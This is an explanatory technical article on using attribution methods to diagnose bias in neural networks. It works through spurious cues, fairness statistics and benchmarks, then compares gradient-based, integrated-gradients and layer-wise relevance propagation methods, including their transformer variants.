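# Explaining neural network decisions in order to diagnose and correct bias

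## What it means to explain a network's decision, and what counts as bias

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, a loan application or a sentence, into an output by arithmetic with a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a procedure runs the network on examples with known answers and adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to those answers. A trained network can be right most of the time for reasons that its users would reject if they knew them. Explaining one of its decisions means working out which parts of the input, or which quantities inside the network, produced the output, and putting the result in a form that a person can follow.

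People often explain a network's decisions in order to find and remove bias. In *Towards Explainable Neural-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, Bennetot, Laurent and colleagues (2019) proposed explaining a network's decision so that developers debugging their own models could correct the bias in its rationale. Many writers go further and claim that nobody can diagnose bias in a network without an explanation. Judging that claim requires fairly exact definitions of "explanation" and "bias", since each word can mean several things.

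### Weights, units and scores

The term "subsymbolic" comes from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who used it in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) to distinguish networks from traditional artificial intelligence programs. Those programs manipulated symbols, which were discrete items that each referred to something in the world. In a network, many small numerical quantities take the place of one symbol, and the operations on them are also numerical.

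Smolensky's description of neural networks still applies. A network consists of simple units, each with a number called its activation. The input sets the activations of the input units. Every other unit computes its activation from those of the units that feed into it, each multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. The activations of the output units encode the answer. Between the input and output units there are usually hidden units, which represent neither the input nor the output. The weights hold what the network has learned, and in that sense they are like the program in an ordinary computer.

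A sub-symbolic system stores its knowledge in numerical weights, not in readable rules or symbols. Training examples specify what a network's outputs should be but not what its hidden units should represent, so nobody can look up a hidden unit's meaning afterwards. *On the integration of symbolic and sub-symbolic techniques for XAI* (Calegari, Ciatto and Omicini, 2020) also attributes the opacity of these systems to the way their knowledge is spread over arrays of real numbers, which people can seldom understand. (XAI stands for explainable artificial intelligence.) MYCIN, an early rule-based medical program, could list the rules that had led to a diagnosis (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, *Symbols and Neurons*, 2026). An ordinary network has no such rules to list, so someone has to reconstruct the explanation after training with a separate procedure, an approach called post-hoc explanation.

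Bennetot and colleagues adopt a definition of interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". An explanation can fail because the observer can't understand it or because it names something other than the cause. They describe an earlier design that failed in the second way. It paired a network with a hand-built store of knowledge, which supplied a line of reasoning in plain English for each output. The store wasn't connected to the network, so the text described what the network should have learned rather than what it had learned. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computes. It matters more than readability for diagnosing bias, because a fluent but unfaithful explanation would hide the faults an auditor is looking for.

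A classifier outputs a score for each possible class, or a single score when there are only two. Its decision is the class with the highest score or, when there is a single score, a yes or no depending on whether that score passes a threshold. Most explanation methods work on the score because, unlike the decision, it varies by degrees.

### A network small enough to follow by hand

Take a network that reads chest X-rays and has just two inputs. The input x1 is 1 if the image contains evidence of a lesion and 0 if not; x2 is 1 if the image carries the tag of a certain hospital and 0 if not. There are two hidden units, h1 and h2, and one output score, f, for disease:

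h1 = ReLU(x1 + 2·x2),  h2 = ReLU(x1 + 2·x2 − 2),  f = h1 − h2

ReLU, the commonest building block of modern networks, leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into 0. For an image with both a lesion and a tag, the input (1,1), h1 is 3, h2 is 1 and the output is 2. The four possible inputs give these values:

| Lesion evidence (x1) | Hospital tag (x2) | h1 | h2 | Score f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
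| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose a clinic treats any score above 1.5 as disease. Every patient with a tag then gets a positive result and every patient without one a negative result, whatever their lungs look like. This example is artificial, but Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a real pneumonia detector with the same fault. It relied on hospital-specific markers in the X-rays, which happened to correlate with how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

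An attribution is a set of numbers that measure how much each input, or each internal feature, contributed to one output of the model. A photograph's attribution typically has one number per pixel, which software displays as a heatmap. For the small network and the input (1,1), an attribution is a pair of numbers, one for the lesion and one for the tag, that together account for the score of 2.

It is not obvious how to divide credit for the score between the tag and the lesion. Removing the lesion evidence leaves the score at 2, which suggests that the lesion contributed nothing. But in an image without the tag, the same evidence raises the score from 0 to 1, so one could also argue that the lesion deserves some credit and that the tag merely masked its effect. Knowing every weight of the network does not settle the question, and attribution methods differ largely in the convention they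 use to settle it.

Some explanations, such as counterfactuals, are not attributions. A counterfactual is a copy of an input, changed as little as possible in one respect to see whether the decision changes. Deleting the tag from (1,1) gives (1,0), which lowers the score to 1 and flips the diagnosis.

### Spurious cues and protected attributes

The hospital tag is a spurious cue, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Such cues are also called shortcuts, confounders, artifacts or Clever Hans features. Another example is a copyright tag that an image classifier used to identify horses. According to Delzer and Bender, networks are prone to this because they tend to learn simple features that are easy to fit rather than complicated ones that are relevant to the task. Ordinary testing often misses the problem because developers usually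 take the test images from the same collection as the training images. The cue works equally well in both, so accuracy looks fine until the model is used on images without the cue.

"Bias" in the other sense is dependence on a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race on which a decision should not depend. *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), a discussion paper from the French financial supervisor, describes the aim of algorithmic fairness as preventing unjustified inequalities, particularly those linked "directly or indirectly" to sensitive personal attributes. The indirect link is through proxies, inputs that carry information about a protected attribute, as a postcode can about race. Through a proxy, a decision can still depend on a protected attribute that has been deleted from the inputs. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and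 colleagues, 2019) compares the problem to orchestra auditions behind a curtain. The jury cannot see the player but can hear the shoes, so orchestras also roll out a carpet or ask candidates to take their shoes off.

Relying on a spurious cue and depending on a protected attribute are faults for different reasons. A model that relies on a spurious cue is mistaken about the world and will sooner or later be wrong. Dependence on a protected attribute can be objectionable on legal or moral grounds even where the attribute predicts the outcome well. But not every use of such an attribute is unfair. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of standardised tests used to predict success at college. Some applicants can pay for coaching and a second attempt, so the same score may mean different things in different groups, and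 a model that takes group membership into account may treat people more fairly than one that ignores it. Finding that a model uses sex or race is therefore a reason to investigate bias, but is not enough to establish it.

The two faults often occur together. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) uses chest X-rays in which the patient's sex is a spurious cue for pneumonia. A model that relies on sex is both inaccurate and discriminatory. An innocuous cue can also lead to a harmful output. Bennetot and colleagues imagine a captioning program trained on photographs in which old people sit on park benches more often than young adults do. The program may then write "senior" whenever there is a bench, regardless of who is sitting on it.

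### Measuring bias by group

To measure reliance on a cue, an auditor sorts the examples by group label, a record of both the class of an example and whether the cue (or the protected attribute) is present in it. Two classes and one cue make four groups. Delzer and Bender built several of their test cases so that the groups made up 49, 1, 1 and 49% of the data. With 1,000 X-rays in those proportions, the small network and its threshold of 1.5 would do as follows:

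| Group | Images | Diagnosis | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, no tag | 490 | healthy | 100% |
| Healthy, tag | 10 | diseased | 0% |
| Diseased, no tag | 10 | healthy | 0% |
| Diseased, tag | 490 | diseased | 100% |

The model's overall accuracy is 980 out of 1,000, or 98%. Its average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the four groups, is 50%, no better than random guessing. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four, is 0%. Overall accuracy is high only because the groups on which the model fails contain few images.

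For protected attributes, the usual statistics compare outcomes between groups. The disparate-impact ratio divides the rate of favourable decisions in the disadvantaged group by the rate in the advantaged group. In an example from Osterrieder's lecture slides, *Algorithmic Fairness*, a lender approves 80% of one group and 60% of another, so the ratio is 60/80, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a widespread rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 counts as evidence of disparate impact. An auditor can compute the ratio from the decisions and group memberships alone, before anyone knows which borrowers will repay.

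Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, applied it to 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe. None of the credit models used the sensitive attributes as inputs. Even so, a logistic regression, a simple model with readable coefficients, had a ratio of 0.67 for the marginalised ethnic and socioeconomic subgroup. A neural network predicted defaults more accurately but had a ratio of 0.58, which means that if both groups had the same number of applicants, it would approve 58 in the disadvantaged group for every 100 in the other.

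So leaving the attributes out did not prevent the disparity, and neither did using a readable model. But an auditor cannot tell from the ratio where the disparity comes from. Some inputs may be proxies for ethnicity. The groups may default at different rates, which would produce unequal approvals even from a model that estimated risk correctly. Past lending decisions may have distorted the models' training records. Each explanation is compatible with a ratio of 0.67, and each would call for a different remedy.

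### Three benchmarks

Much of the evidence on finding and correcting bias comes from a few public datasets in which researchers know the cue or the attribute in advance.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the spurious cue. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) reports that 95% of the birds are on a matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard image network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% average accuracy on new images, but 60.0% on the worst group. On the training images, it was almost perfect in every group. A network can fit the few exceptions in its training data and still rely on the background everywhere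 else, so high training accuracy doesn't rule out this bias.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces, which the same researchers turned into a test by asking for hair colour, blond or dark, with gender as the spurious cue. Average accuracy on this test was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) lists 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men in the training set, so about 94% of the blond people are women. But the set also contains 71,629 women with dark hair, so a model that called every woman blond would do badly. Gender is a more reliable cue for men, since calling them all dark-haired is wrong for only 2% of them. Because gender is also a protected attribute, studies of shortcuts and studies of fairness can both use CelebA.

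To build the Bias in Bios dataset, De-Arteaga and colleagues collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations and removed the opening sentence, which names the occupation. They then trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the remaining text and measured the gap in true positive rates between women and men. For surgeons, this gap is the share of female surgeons whom the classifier labels correctly minus the share of male surgeons it labels correctly. The gap tended to rise with the percentage of women in an occupation, with a correlation of 0.82 for their neural network.

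Such a gap compounds an existing imbalance. If 30% of the people in an occupation are women, and the classifier recognises 60% of them but 80% of the men, women make up only 24% of the people it correctly identifies. A recruiter who relied on the classifier would start from that pool. De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies. The gaps shrank and overall accuracy stayed about the same, but the correlation for the neural network was still 0.74. Substantial gaps remained, evidently because other words in the biographies served as proxies for gender.

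### Whether diagnosis needs explanation

The case for explanation often starts from an example like the one in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023). Developers have to identify a bias before they can correct it, and they have identified one if an attribution method shows that an applicant's gender contributed more than anything else to the refusal of a home loan. AI policy also often links explainability with fairness. *Beyond XAI* (2023) cites a count in which 26 of the 28 sets of AI principles that deal with explainability also deal with fairness. Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 articles on the subject and found that claims about the link vary in strength. Some articles say only that explanation may help, while others treat it as a necessary condition for fairness. One source that Deck and colleagues quote calls understanding a system's inner workings "a precondition for ensuring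 their safety and fairness".

A serious argument for the strong version is that group measures require someone to know which groups to compare. An auditor can compute worst-group accuracy for the hospital tag only after someone has thought of the tag and recorded which images carry it, and Delzer and Bender note that such annotations are rarely available. Even when a statistic reveals a disparity, as in Alcarva's credit models, it doesn't identify the cause.

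Deck and colleagues point out, however, that a model can be checked against formal fairness criteria without an explanation, by comparing its decision rates across groups, and they cite authors who think audits do not require explanations. Swap tests also establish a cause. In a well-known hiring experiment described by De-Arteaga and colleagues, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, varying the names to signal gender and race and keeping everything else the same, so any difference in interview invitations was an effect of the name. They did not need to know how the employers reasoned, and an auditor can run the same test on a network. Bias can sometimes be corrected without an explanation too. Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy by training with group labels, and Alcarva raised the ratio to 0.85 by changing the weight of each training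 example.

Explanations can also mislead. Deck and colleagues stress that a low attribution for a protected attribute is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal outcomes between groups, because other inputs can act as proxies for the attribute and the groups may differ in the outcome itself. The home-loan example works only if gender is among the inputs. Alcarva's models did not take the sensitive attributes as inputs, so an attribution would have had no entry for them, and a careless reader could have concluded that the models were unbiased.

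Bennetot and colleagues allow that an explanation is not always necessary, for instance when people have already studied and evaluated a model extensively. But Bertrand and Mullainathan knew they wanted to vary the names on the résumés before they sent any out. Someone who does not know that X-rays carry hospital tags would not think to swap them. The claim for explanation is most plausible when people do not know which cue to test. How often attributions lead people to a cue they did not already suspect is an empirical question.

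## Attributing a decision to inputs with gradients and relevance propagation

Attributions sometimes reveal a cue that nobody set out to test. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, computed them for a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for. Most of the words with high attributions made sense, such as "how many" in questions that ask for a number, but the name "charles" also counted as evidence for a yes/no question. In a network that predicts the activity of molecules, they noticed that atoms with different neighbours had identical attributions, and traced this to a flaw in the network's architecture. These two cases are little evidence of how often attributions reveal such problems.

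Gradient and relevance-propagation methods compute attributions from the network's own weights and activations. Many require little more computation than running the network once. Their attributions also differ considerably. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. For the input (1,1), an image with both a lesion and a hospital tag, some methods attribute two-thirds of the small X-ray network's score to the tag, while others attribute none of it to either input.

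### Which score to explain

An attribution divides up a single number, so an auditor has to choose that number first. The obvious choice is the score of the class that the network picked. This can mislead, because the decision depends on how the scores compare. Suppose a network scores two diseases, A and B, from the same two inputs:

A = x1,  B = 2 − 3·x2

With both the lesion and the tag present, A scores 1 and B scores −1, so the diagnosis is A. Without the tag, B would score 2 and the diagnosis would be B. The tag therefore changes the diagnosis, but A's score does not depend on it, so an attribution of that score gives the tag 0. An attribution of the difference between the scores, A − B = x1 + 3·x2 − 2, gives the tag 3 and the lesion 1. Conversely, a cue that raises both scores equally gets a large attribution for each, although it has no effect on the diagnosis.

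In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied models that had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. They took the score of the predicted form minus the score of the other form, and attributed this difference to the inputs. Similarly, an auditor who wants to know why a classifier labelled a woman's biography "nurse" and not "surgeon" should explain the difference between the two labels' scores.

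Researchers usually use the scores from before the softmax, the final step that turns them into probabilities, because probabilities flatten out near 1. With two classes and a probability of 0.999, the slope of the probability is only about a thousandth of the slope of the score difference.

### Gradients and their variants

The gradient is the list of a score's slopes. For each input, it measures how fast the score changes when that input increases slightly and the others stay fixed:

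G_i(x) = ∂f/∂x_i

Computing the gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network, using the same software that trains the weights. For the small network and the input (1,0), a lesion without a tag, only h1 is active and the gradient is (1,2). The tag has the larger slope even though the image has no tag, because a gradient describes what would change the score rather than what produced it.

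Multiplying each slope by the value of its input corrects for that:

GI_i(x) = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

In a linear model this is the coefficient times the feature value, a product that practitioners regularly inspect when debugging, as Sundararajan and colleagues note. For (1,0) it gives (1,0), which correctly assigns the whole score of 1 to the lesion.

At (1,1) both methods fail. Both hidden units are active there, so a slight increase in either input raises h1 and h2 by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels it. The gradient is therefore (0,0), and so is the gradient times the input. The output has saturated, since it rises with x1 + 2·x2 until that sum reaches 2 and then stays at 2. An auditor who relied on the gradient would not see that the tag matters, although deleting it flips the diagnosis. Gradients lack a property that Sundararajan and colleagues require of attribution methods and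 call sensitivity. It means that if an input differs from a reference input in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution.

Gradients in deep networks are also noisy, because the slopes can change erratically between nearly identical inputs. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n copies of the input, each with different random noise added:

SG_i(x) = (1/n) · Σ_k ∂f/∂x_i (x + noise_k)

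SmoothGrad requires n backward passes. For the small network at (1,1), Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each input puts about 18% of the copies on the sloping part of the function, and the average gradient is about (0.18, 0.36). With a standard deviation of 0.1, almost none of the copies land there and the result is (0,0) again. Whether the tag shows up therefore depends on the noise level. Arras and colleagues left SmoothGrad out of their comparison partly because someone who does not know the right explanation has no criterion for tuning such settings.

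Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass so that each ReLU passes a signal back only if the unit was active and the signal is positive. In the small network, the signal arriving at h2 is −1, so the method discards it and keeps only the slopes of h1, which are (1,2). This looks better than (0,0), but only because the method ignores one of the two hidden units. It also gives (1,2) for the image without a tag.

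A different wiring of the same function exposes the problem. For inputs that are not negative, the following network has exactly the same output as the original:

f = 2 − ReLU(2 − x1 − 2·x2)

At (1,1) the network's only ReLU is inactive, so Guided Backpropagation returns (0,0). Sundararajan and colleagues used a one-input version of this network to show that the plain gradient lacks sensitivity. They note that Guided Backpropagation lacks it too, because it passes nothing back through a ReLU that is inactive at the input. They also argue for implementation invariance, which requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. Guided Backpropagation violates this requirement, though the plain gradient satisfies it. An engineer's choice between two equivalent designs could therefore determine whether an auditor using Guided Backpropagation sees the tag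 in the explanation.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is a method for image networks, and it explains the score through a late layer of the network instead of through the pixels. In a convolutional network, such a layer outputs a set of feature maps. Each map is a coarse grid of activations that records where in the image some pattern occurs. If A_k is the k-th map, Grad-CAM computes

w_k = the average of ∂f/∂A_k over all cells of the grid
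map = ReLU(Σ_k w_k · A_k)

Software then enlarges the result to the size of the image. The method requires a forward pass and part of a backward pass. Its main limitation is low resolution. A common layout places a 7 by 7 grid over an image 224 pixels wide, so each cell is 32 pixels wide, and a small hospital tag may share its cell with part of a shoulder. The final ReLU also removes from the map any region that counts against the class.

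Grad-CAM needs a final layer laid out as an image, and some recent networks do not have one. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, tested it on one such vision network, EfficientViT, using the Pointing Game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. Grad-CAM did worse than a randomly placed point. They also found that a fixed blob in the middle of the picture gets a nearly perfect score when the objects are large and centred, so a good result on this test means less than a bad one.

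### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The method requires a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

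For the small network with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1), the line consists of the points (α, α). The sum x1 + 2·x2 is 3α, which reaches 2 when α is 2/3. The gradient is (1,2) up to that point and (0,0) after it, so its average is (2/3, 4/3). The attribution is therefore (0.67, 1.33), and the tag gets twice as much as the lesion.

These numbers add up to 2, the score at the input minus the score at the baseline. Integrated gradients always have this property, called completeness, because integrating the gradient along a path gives the total change in the score. Completeness implies sensitivity. The method also satisfies implementation invariance because it uses only gradients of the function as a whole, so it gives (0.67, 1.33) for the rewired network as well.

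Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, each of which requires a gradient computation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that with 20 to 300 points, the attributions usually add up to within 5% of the difference in output between the input and the baseline, though they used up to 1,000 points for a translation system. They advise checking this total. With 10 points, the small network's attributions are (0.6, 1.2), which add up to only 1.8, so 10 points are too few. With 100 points, the total is 1.98.

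More than one attribution can satisfy completeness. A path that adds the lesion first and then the tag gives (1,1), while a path that adds the tag first gives (0,2), and both add up to 2. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only path that always gives equal credit to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. This is a reasonable convention, but the line runs through images with a half-faded tag, which may never have appeared in the training data.

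### How a baseline can hide the cue

The usual advice is to pick a baseline that scores near zero and conveys "a complete absence of signal", as Sundararajan and colleagues put it. They suggest a black image for object recognition and a vector of zeros for text. An auditor looking for bias needs a more specific baseline.

Suppose someone explains the diagnosis at (1,1) by comparison with a healthy patient from the same hospital. The baseline is then (0,1), with the tag already present. The score is 2 at both the baseline and the input, so there is no difference to divide up, and the attribution is (0,0). The tag's attribution would be 0 whatever the network computed, because the formula multiplies the tag's average slope by x2 − x′2, which is 0. This is a correct account of the difference between the two patients' scores, but an auditor could easily misread it as showing that the tag doesn't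 affect the diagnosis. A baseline of (1,0), which keeps the lesion and removes the tag, gives (0,1) and attributes the whole difference to the tag.

The check for a near-zero score would have revealed the problem here, since a healthy patient scores 2. Other common baselines weaken the cue in ways that are harder to notice. Sarpong and Commey list the average input and random samples from the training data among the standard choices. If the four groups make up 49, 1, 1 and 49% of the training images, as in the earlier example, the average image is (0.5, 0.5). It contains half a tag, and with this baseline the attribution shrinks to (0.17, 0.33).

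Random training images are somewhat better baselines. According to *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024), attributions averaged over random baselines add up to the score minus the baselines' mean score. For the same training data, this total is 2 − 1.01 = 0.99, of which 0.66 goes to the tag. This is half the tag's attribution with the (0,0) baseline, because half of the baseline images also carry the tag. A common cue therefore gets a smaller attribution than a rare one with the same effect.

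If the baseline is a black image, any pixel that is also black in the input gets an attribution of exactly zero. A cue made of black pixels, such as a dark border left by one type of scanner, therefore cannot appear in the heatmap.

The baseline must lack the suspected cue. This is easy to arrange for a known cue, such as a hospital tag, but harder when nobody knows what to suspect, which is when attributions would be most useful. A sensible precaution is to repeat the explanation with several quite different baselines, such as black, white and blurred images.

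### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, until it reaches the input. The shares are called relevance. Under LRP's guiding principle, conservation, the relevance in every layer should add up to the score. LRP takes one forward and one backward pass, and the user doesn't choose a baseline.

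The simplest version, the 0 rule, divides relevance in proportion to what each unit contributed in the forward pass. If a_i is the activation of unit i, w_ij the weight of its connection to unit j, and b_j the constant (the bias term) that unit j adds to its weighted inputs, then

z_j = Σ_i a_i·w_ij + b_j
R_i = Σ_j (a_i·w_ij / z_j) · R_j

In the small network at (1,1), h1 contributes 3 to the score of 2 and h2 contributes −1, so these are their relevances. h1 passes 1 to the lesion and 2 to the tag. The sum in h2 is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, so it passes −1 to the lesion, −2 to the tag and +2 to its constant. The lesion and the tag each end up with a relevance of 0, and h2's constant receives the entire score of 2.

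Relevance under the 0 rule matches the gradient times the input because, in a ReLU network, the ratio of a unit's relevance to its activation follows the same backward recursion as the gradient. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) treats the two as one method. The 0 rule therefore has the same saturation problem as gradient times input.

It has a numerical problem too. If two inputs contribute 5 and −4.99 to a unit, their sum is 0.01, and the rule turns a relevance of 1 into 500 for one input and −499 for the other. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, trained a small network on handwritten digits with uneven grey backgrounds. It reached 91% accuracy on new images, but the pixels that the 0 rule ranked highest were not very relevant to the digit. Several modified rules deal with this:

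- The epsilon rule adds a small number ε, with the same sign as z_j, to the denominator. With ε = 0.1, the 500 and −499 become about 45 and −45. The extra term absorbs the rest of the relevance.
- The gamma rule replaces each weight w by w + γ·max(0, w), which favours positive contributions over negative ones.
- The positive-only rule drops negative contributions altogether, and is the limit of the gamma rule as γ grows.

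Nyiri and Gibaru describe a common recipe for image networks that uses the gamma rule in layers near the input and the gamma or epsilon rule in higher layers.

The treatment of the constants matters as well. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, regard the relevance that goes to a constant as conserved, since one can think of the constant as an extra unit. They mention two alternatives: sharing it equally among the inputs, or leaving the constants out of the calculation. Applied to the small network at (1,1), these choices lead to quite different explanations of one decision:

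| Rule | Lesion | Tag | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 rule, constant keeps its share | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 rule, constant's share split equally | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 rule, constant left out of the denominator | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 1 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| Positive-only rule | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0 |

The positive-only rule gives the same answer as integrated gradients from (0,0), but this agreement is unreliable. In the rewired network, the whole score comes from the constant 2 and the single ReLU contributes nothing, so the rule gives both inputs 0. Sundararajan and colleagues showed with a similar pair of networks that LRP lacks implementation invariance.

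The positive-only rule can also hide discrimination. Suppose a hiring score of 2 is the sum of 3 points for qualifications and −1 for being a woman. The 0 rule assigns 3 and −1 to these inputs, while the positive-only rule assigns 2 and 0, which hides the penalty. Anyone looking for discrimination against a group therefore needs a rule that keeps negative contributions.

Recent work tries to reduce the number of choices or justify them better. Nyiri and Gibaru's own rule avoids dividing by z_j, so it has no ε or γ to set, though it satisfies conservation only up to a constant factor. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) measures the faithfulness of several combinations of rules on each of three networks trained on gene activity, and keeps the best combination for each. LRP tuned this way was more faithful than the other methods on all three networks. In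 *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026), Xiong, Schnake and colleagues define relevance for any set of units, including sets that span several layers, and scale it so that the total is always 1. This makes relevance values comparable between layers, which earlier versions did not guarantee.

### What has to change for transformers

The transformer is the architecture of today's language models and of many image classifiers. It cuts its input into tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of an image, and mixes information between them by a step called attention:

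A = softmax(Q·Kᵀ/√d),  O = A·V

The network computes the arrays Q, K and V from the tokens, and d is a fixed size. Each row of A holds weights that add up to 1 and determine how much one token takes from each of the others. The standard LRP rules assume fixed weights, but A, like V, depends on the input. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues found that gradients in transformers do not reliably identify the inputs' contributions, and named attention and layer normalisation as the main reasons.

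Layer normalisation rescales a token's activations to a standard spread. If all the activations double, the output stays almost the same, so the slope in that direction is close to zero and the gradient times the input sums to almost zero. Achtibat and colleagues note that with typical settings, more than 99% of the relevance would be assigned to a constant term. Ali and colleagues avoid this by treating the measured spread as a fixed number during the backward pass, and AttnLRP does the same.

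The two methods part ways on attention. Ali and colleagues' version, conservative propagation or CP-LRP, also treats A as fixed and sends all the relevance through V. AttnLRP splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors, and then sends A's half back through the softmax to Q and K. If s_i is the softmax output for the score x_i, the rule for that step is

R_i(new) = x_i · (R_i − s_i · Σ_j R_j)

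For two scores of 2 and 0, the softmax gives 0.88 and 0.12. A relevance of 1 on the first output becomes 2 × (1 − 0.88), or 0.24, on the first score, and the remaining 0.76 goes to a hidden constant. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by arguing that a softmax has a non-zero output even when all its inputs are zero, much as if it contained a constant.

They compared the methods by replacing tokens in order of relevance. If an attribution is faithful, replacing the most relevant tokens first should lower the score quickly, and replacing the least relevant first should lower it slowly. The figures give the area between the two curves, so higher is better:

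| Method | Image classifier | Film reviews | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted | 0.27 | −0.82 | 2.01 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

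AttnLRP has the best score in every column. For the image classifier, though, nearly all of its advantage over the original CP-LRP comes from switching to the gamma rule, and the new treatment of attention adds only 0.13. That treatment makes a larger difference on the two language tasks, where both methods use the epsilon rule.

A different test reverses the ranking. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the output of a BERT language model changed when single words were removed from short film reviews. The correlation with these changes was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews the two were about equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. The correlation for integrated gradients was close to 0 on both short and longer reviews. Removing single words is not a perfect standard either, because it misses the importance of words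 that are redundant with each other.

You et al. also showed that AttnLRP's equal split depends on the order of multiplication. The product of inputs 2, 3 and 4 is 24 under any grouping, but (2·3)·4 gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while 2·(3·4) gives 12, 6 and 6. They then built two networks that computed the same function of digit images and differed only in this grouping. The two networks' AttnLRP attributions had a correlation of 0.79, while their integrated gradients attributions were identical.

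The best method also varies with the model. Arras and colleagues tested attributions on about 29,000 sentences in which the form of a verb depends on its subject, and counted how often the subject was among the two words or word pieces with the highest relevance. On a Llama 3.2 model with a billion parameters, AttnLRP succeeded for 88% of the sentences and the version with fixed attention weights for 69%. On GPT2-small, the figures were 71% and 74%, and a third method, ALTI-Logit, reached 87%. The researchers could not explain why the model families differed. Gradient times input did little or no better than chance on both models. An auditor therefore can't assume that the best method in a published comparison will also be the best for another model. The study also showed that a few changes to the forward pass turn an ordinary gradient-times-input calculation into LRP or AttnLRP, which makes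 these methods easier to try. For AttnLRP, this approach ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the earlier software.

Later refinements mostly extend the rules to parts of the network that AttnLRP leaves out. A transformer receives each token's position separately from its content. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, pointed out that AttnLRP gives positional information no relevance, which breaks conservation when the network adds that information at the input. Their rules divide relevance between content and position. On a 7-billion-parameter LLaMa 2 model trained to classify film reviews, this lowered the error from 6.5 to 6.3 in a removal test and from 7.6 to 6.5 in a second test that also alters the input. Results on image classifiers were mixed. Such rules would matter for a model that relies on the position of something in the input as a spurious cue.

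CP-LRP's simpler approach of holding the attention weights fixed is also still in use. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes one such method, DAVE, from the same year. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) addresses the need to write new rules for each architecture by running LRP on the graph of elementary operations that training software already records.

Nishankar and colleagues did something similar for vision transformers that reduce the image's resolution in stages. They sorted these networks' operations into four types and gave each type one conserving rule. Without such rules, software falls back on raw gradients, and in five of these networks the total relevance either fell to exactly zero in the deeper layers or grew to several times the score. The heatmaps still looked plausible and did well on localisation tests, because a map whose values add up to zero still has a highest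 point. An auditor can detect this fault by adding up the relevance in each layer and comparing the total with the score. Passing this check is not enough, because the 0 rule conserves the small network's score perfectly but assigns all 2 points to the constant and none to the tag.

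## Attributing a decision by removing or replacing inputs

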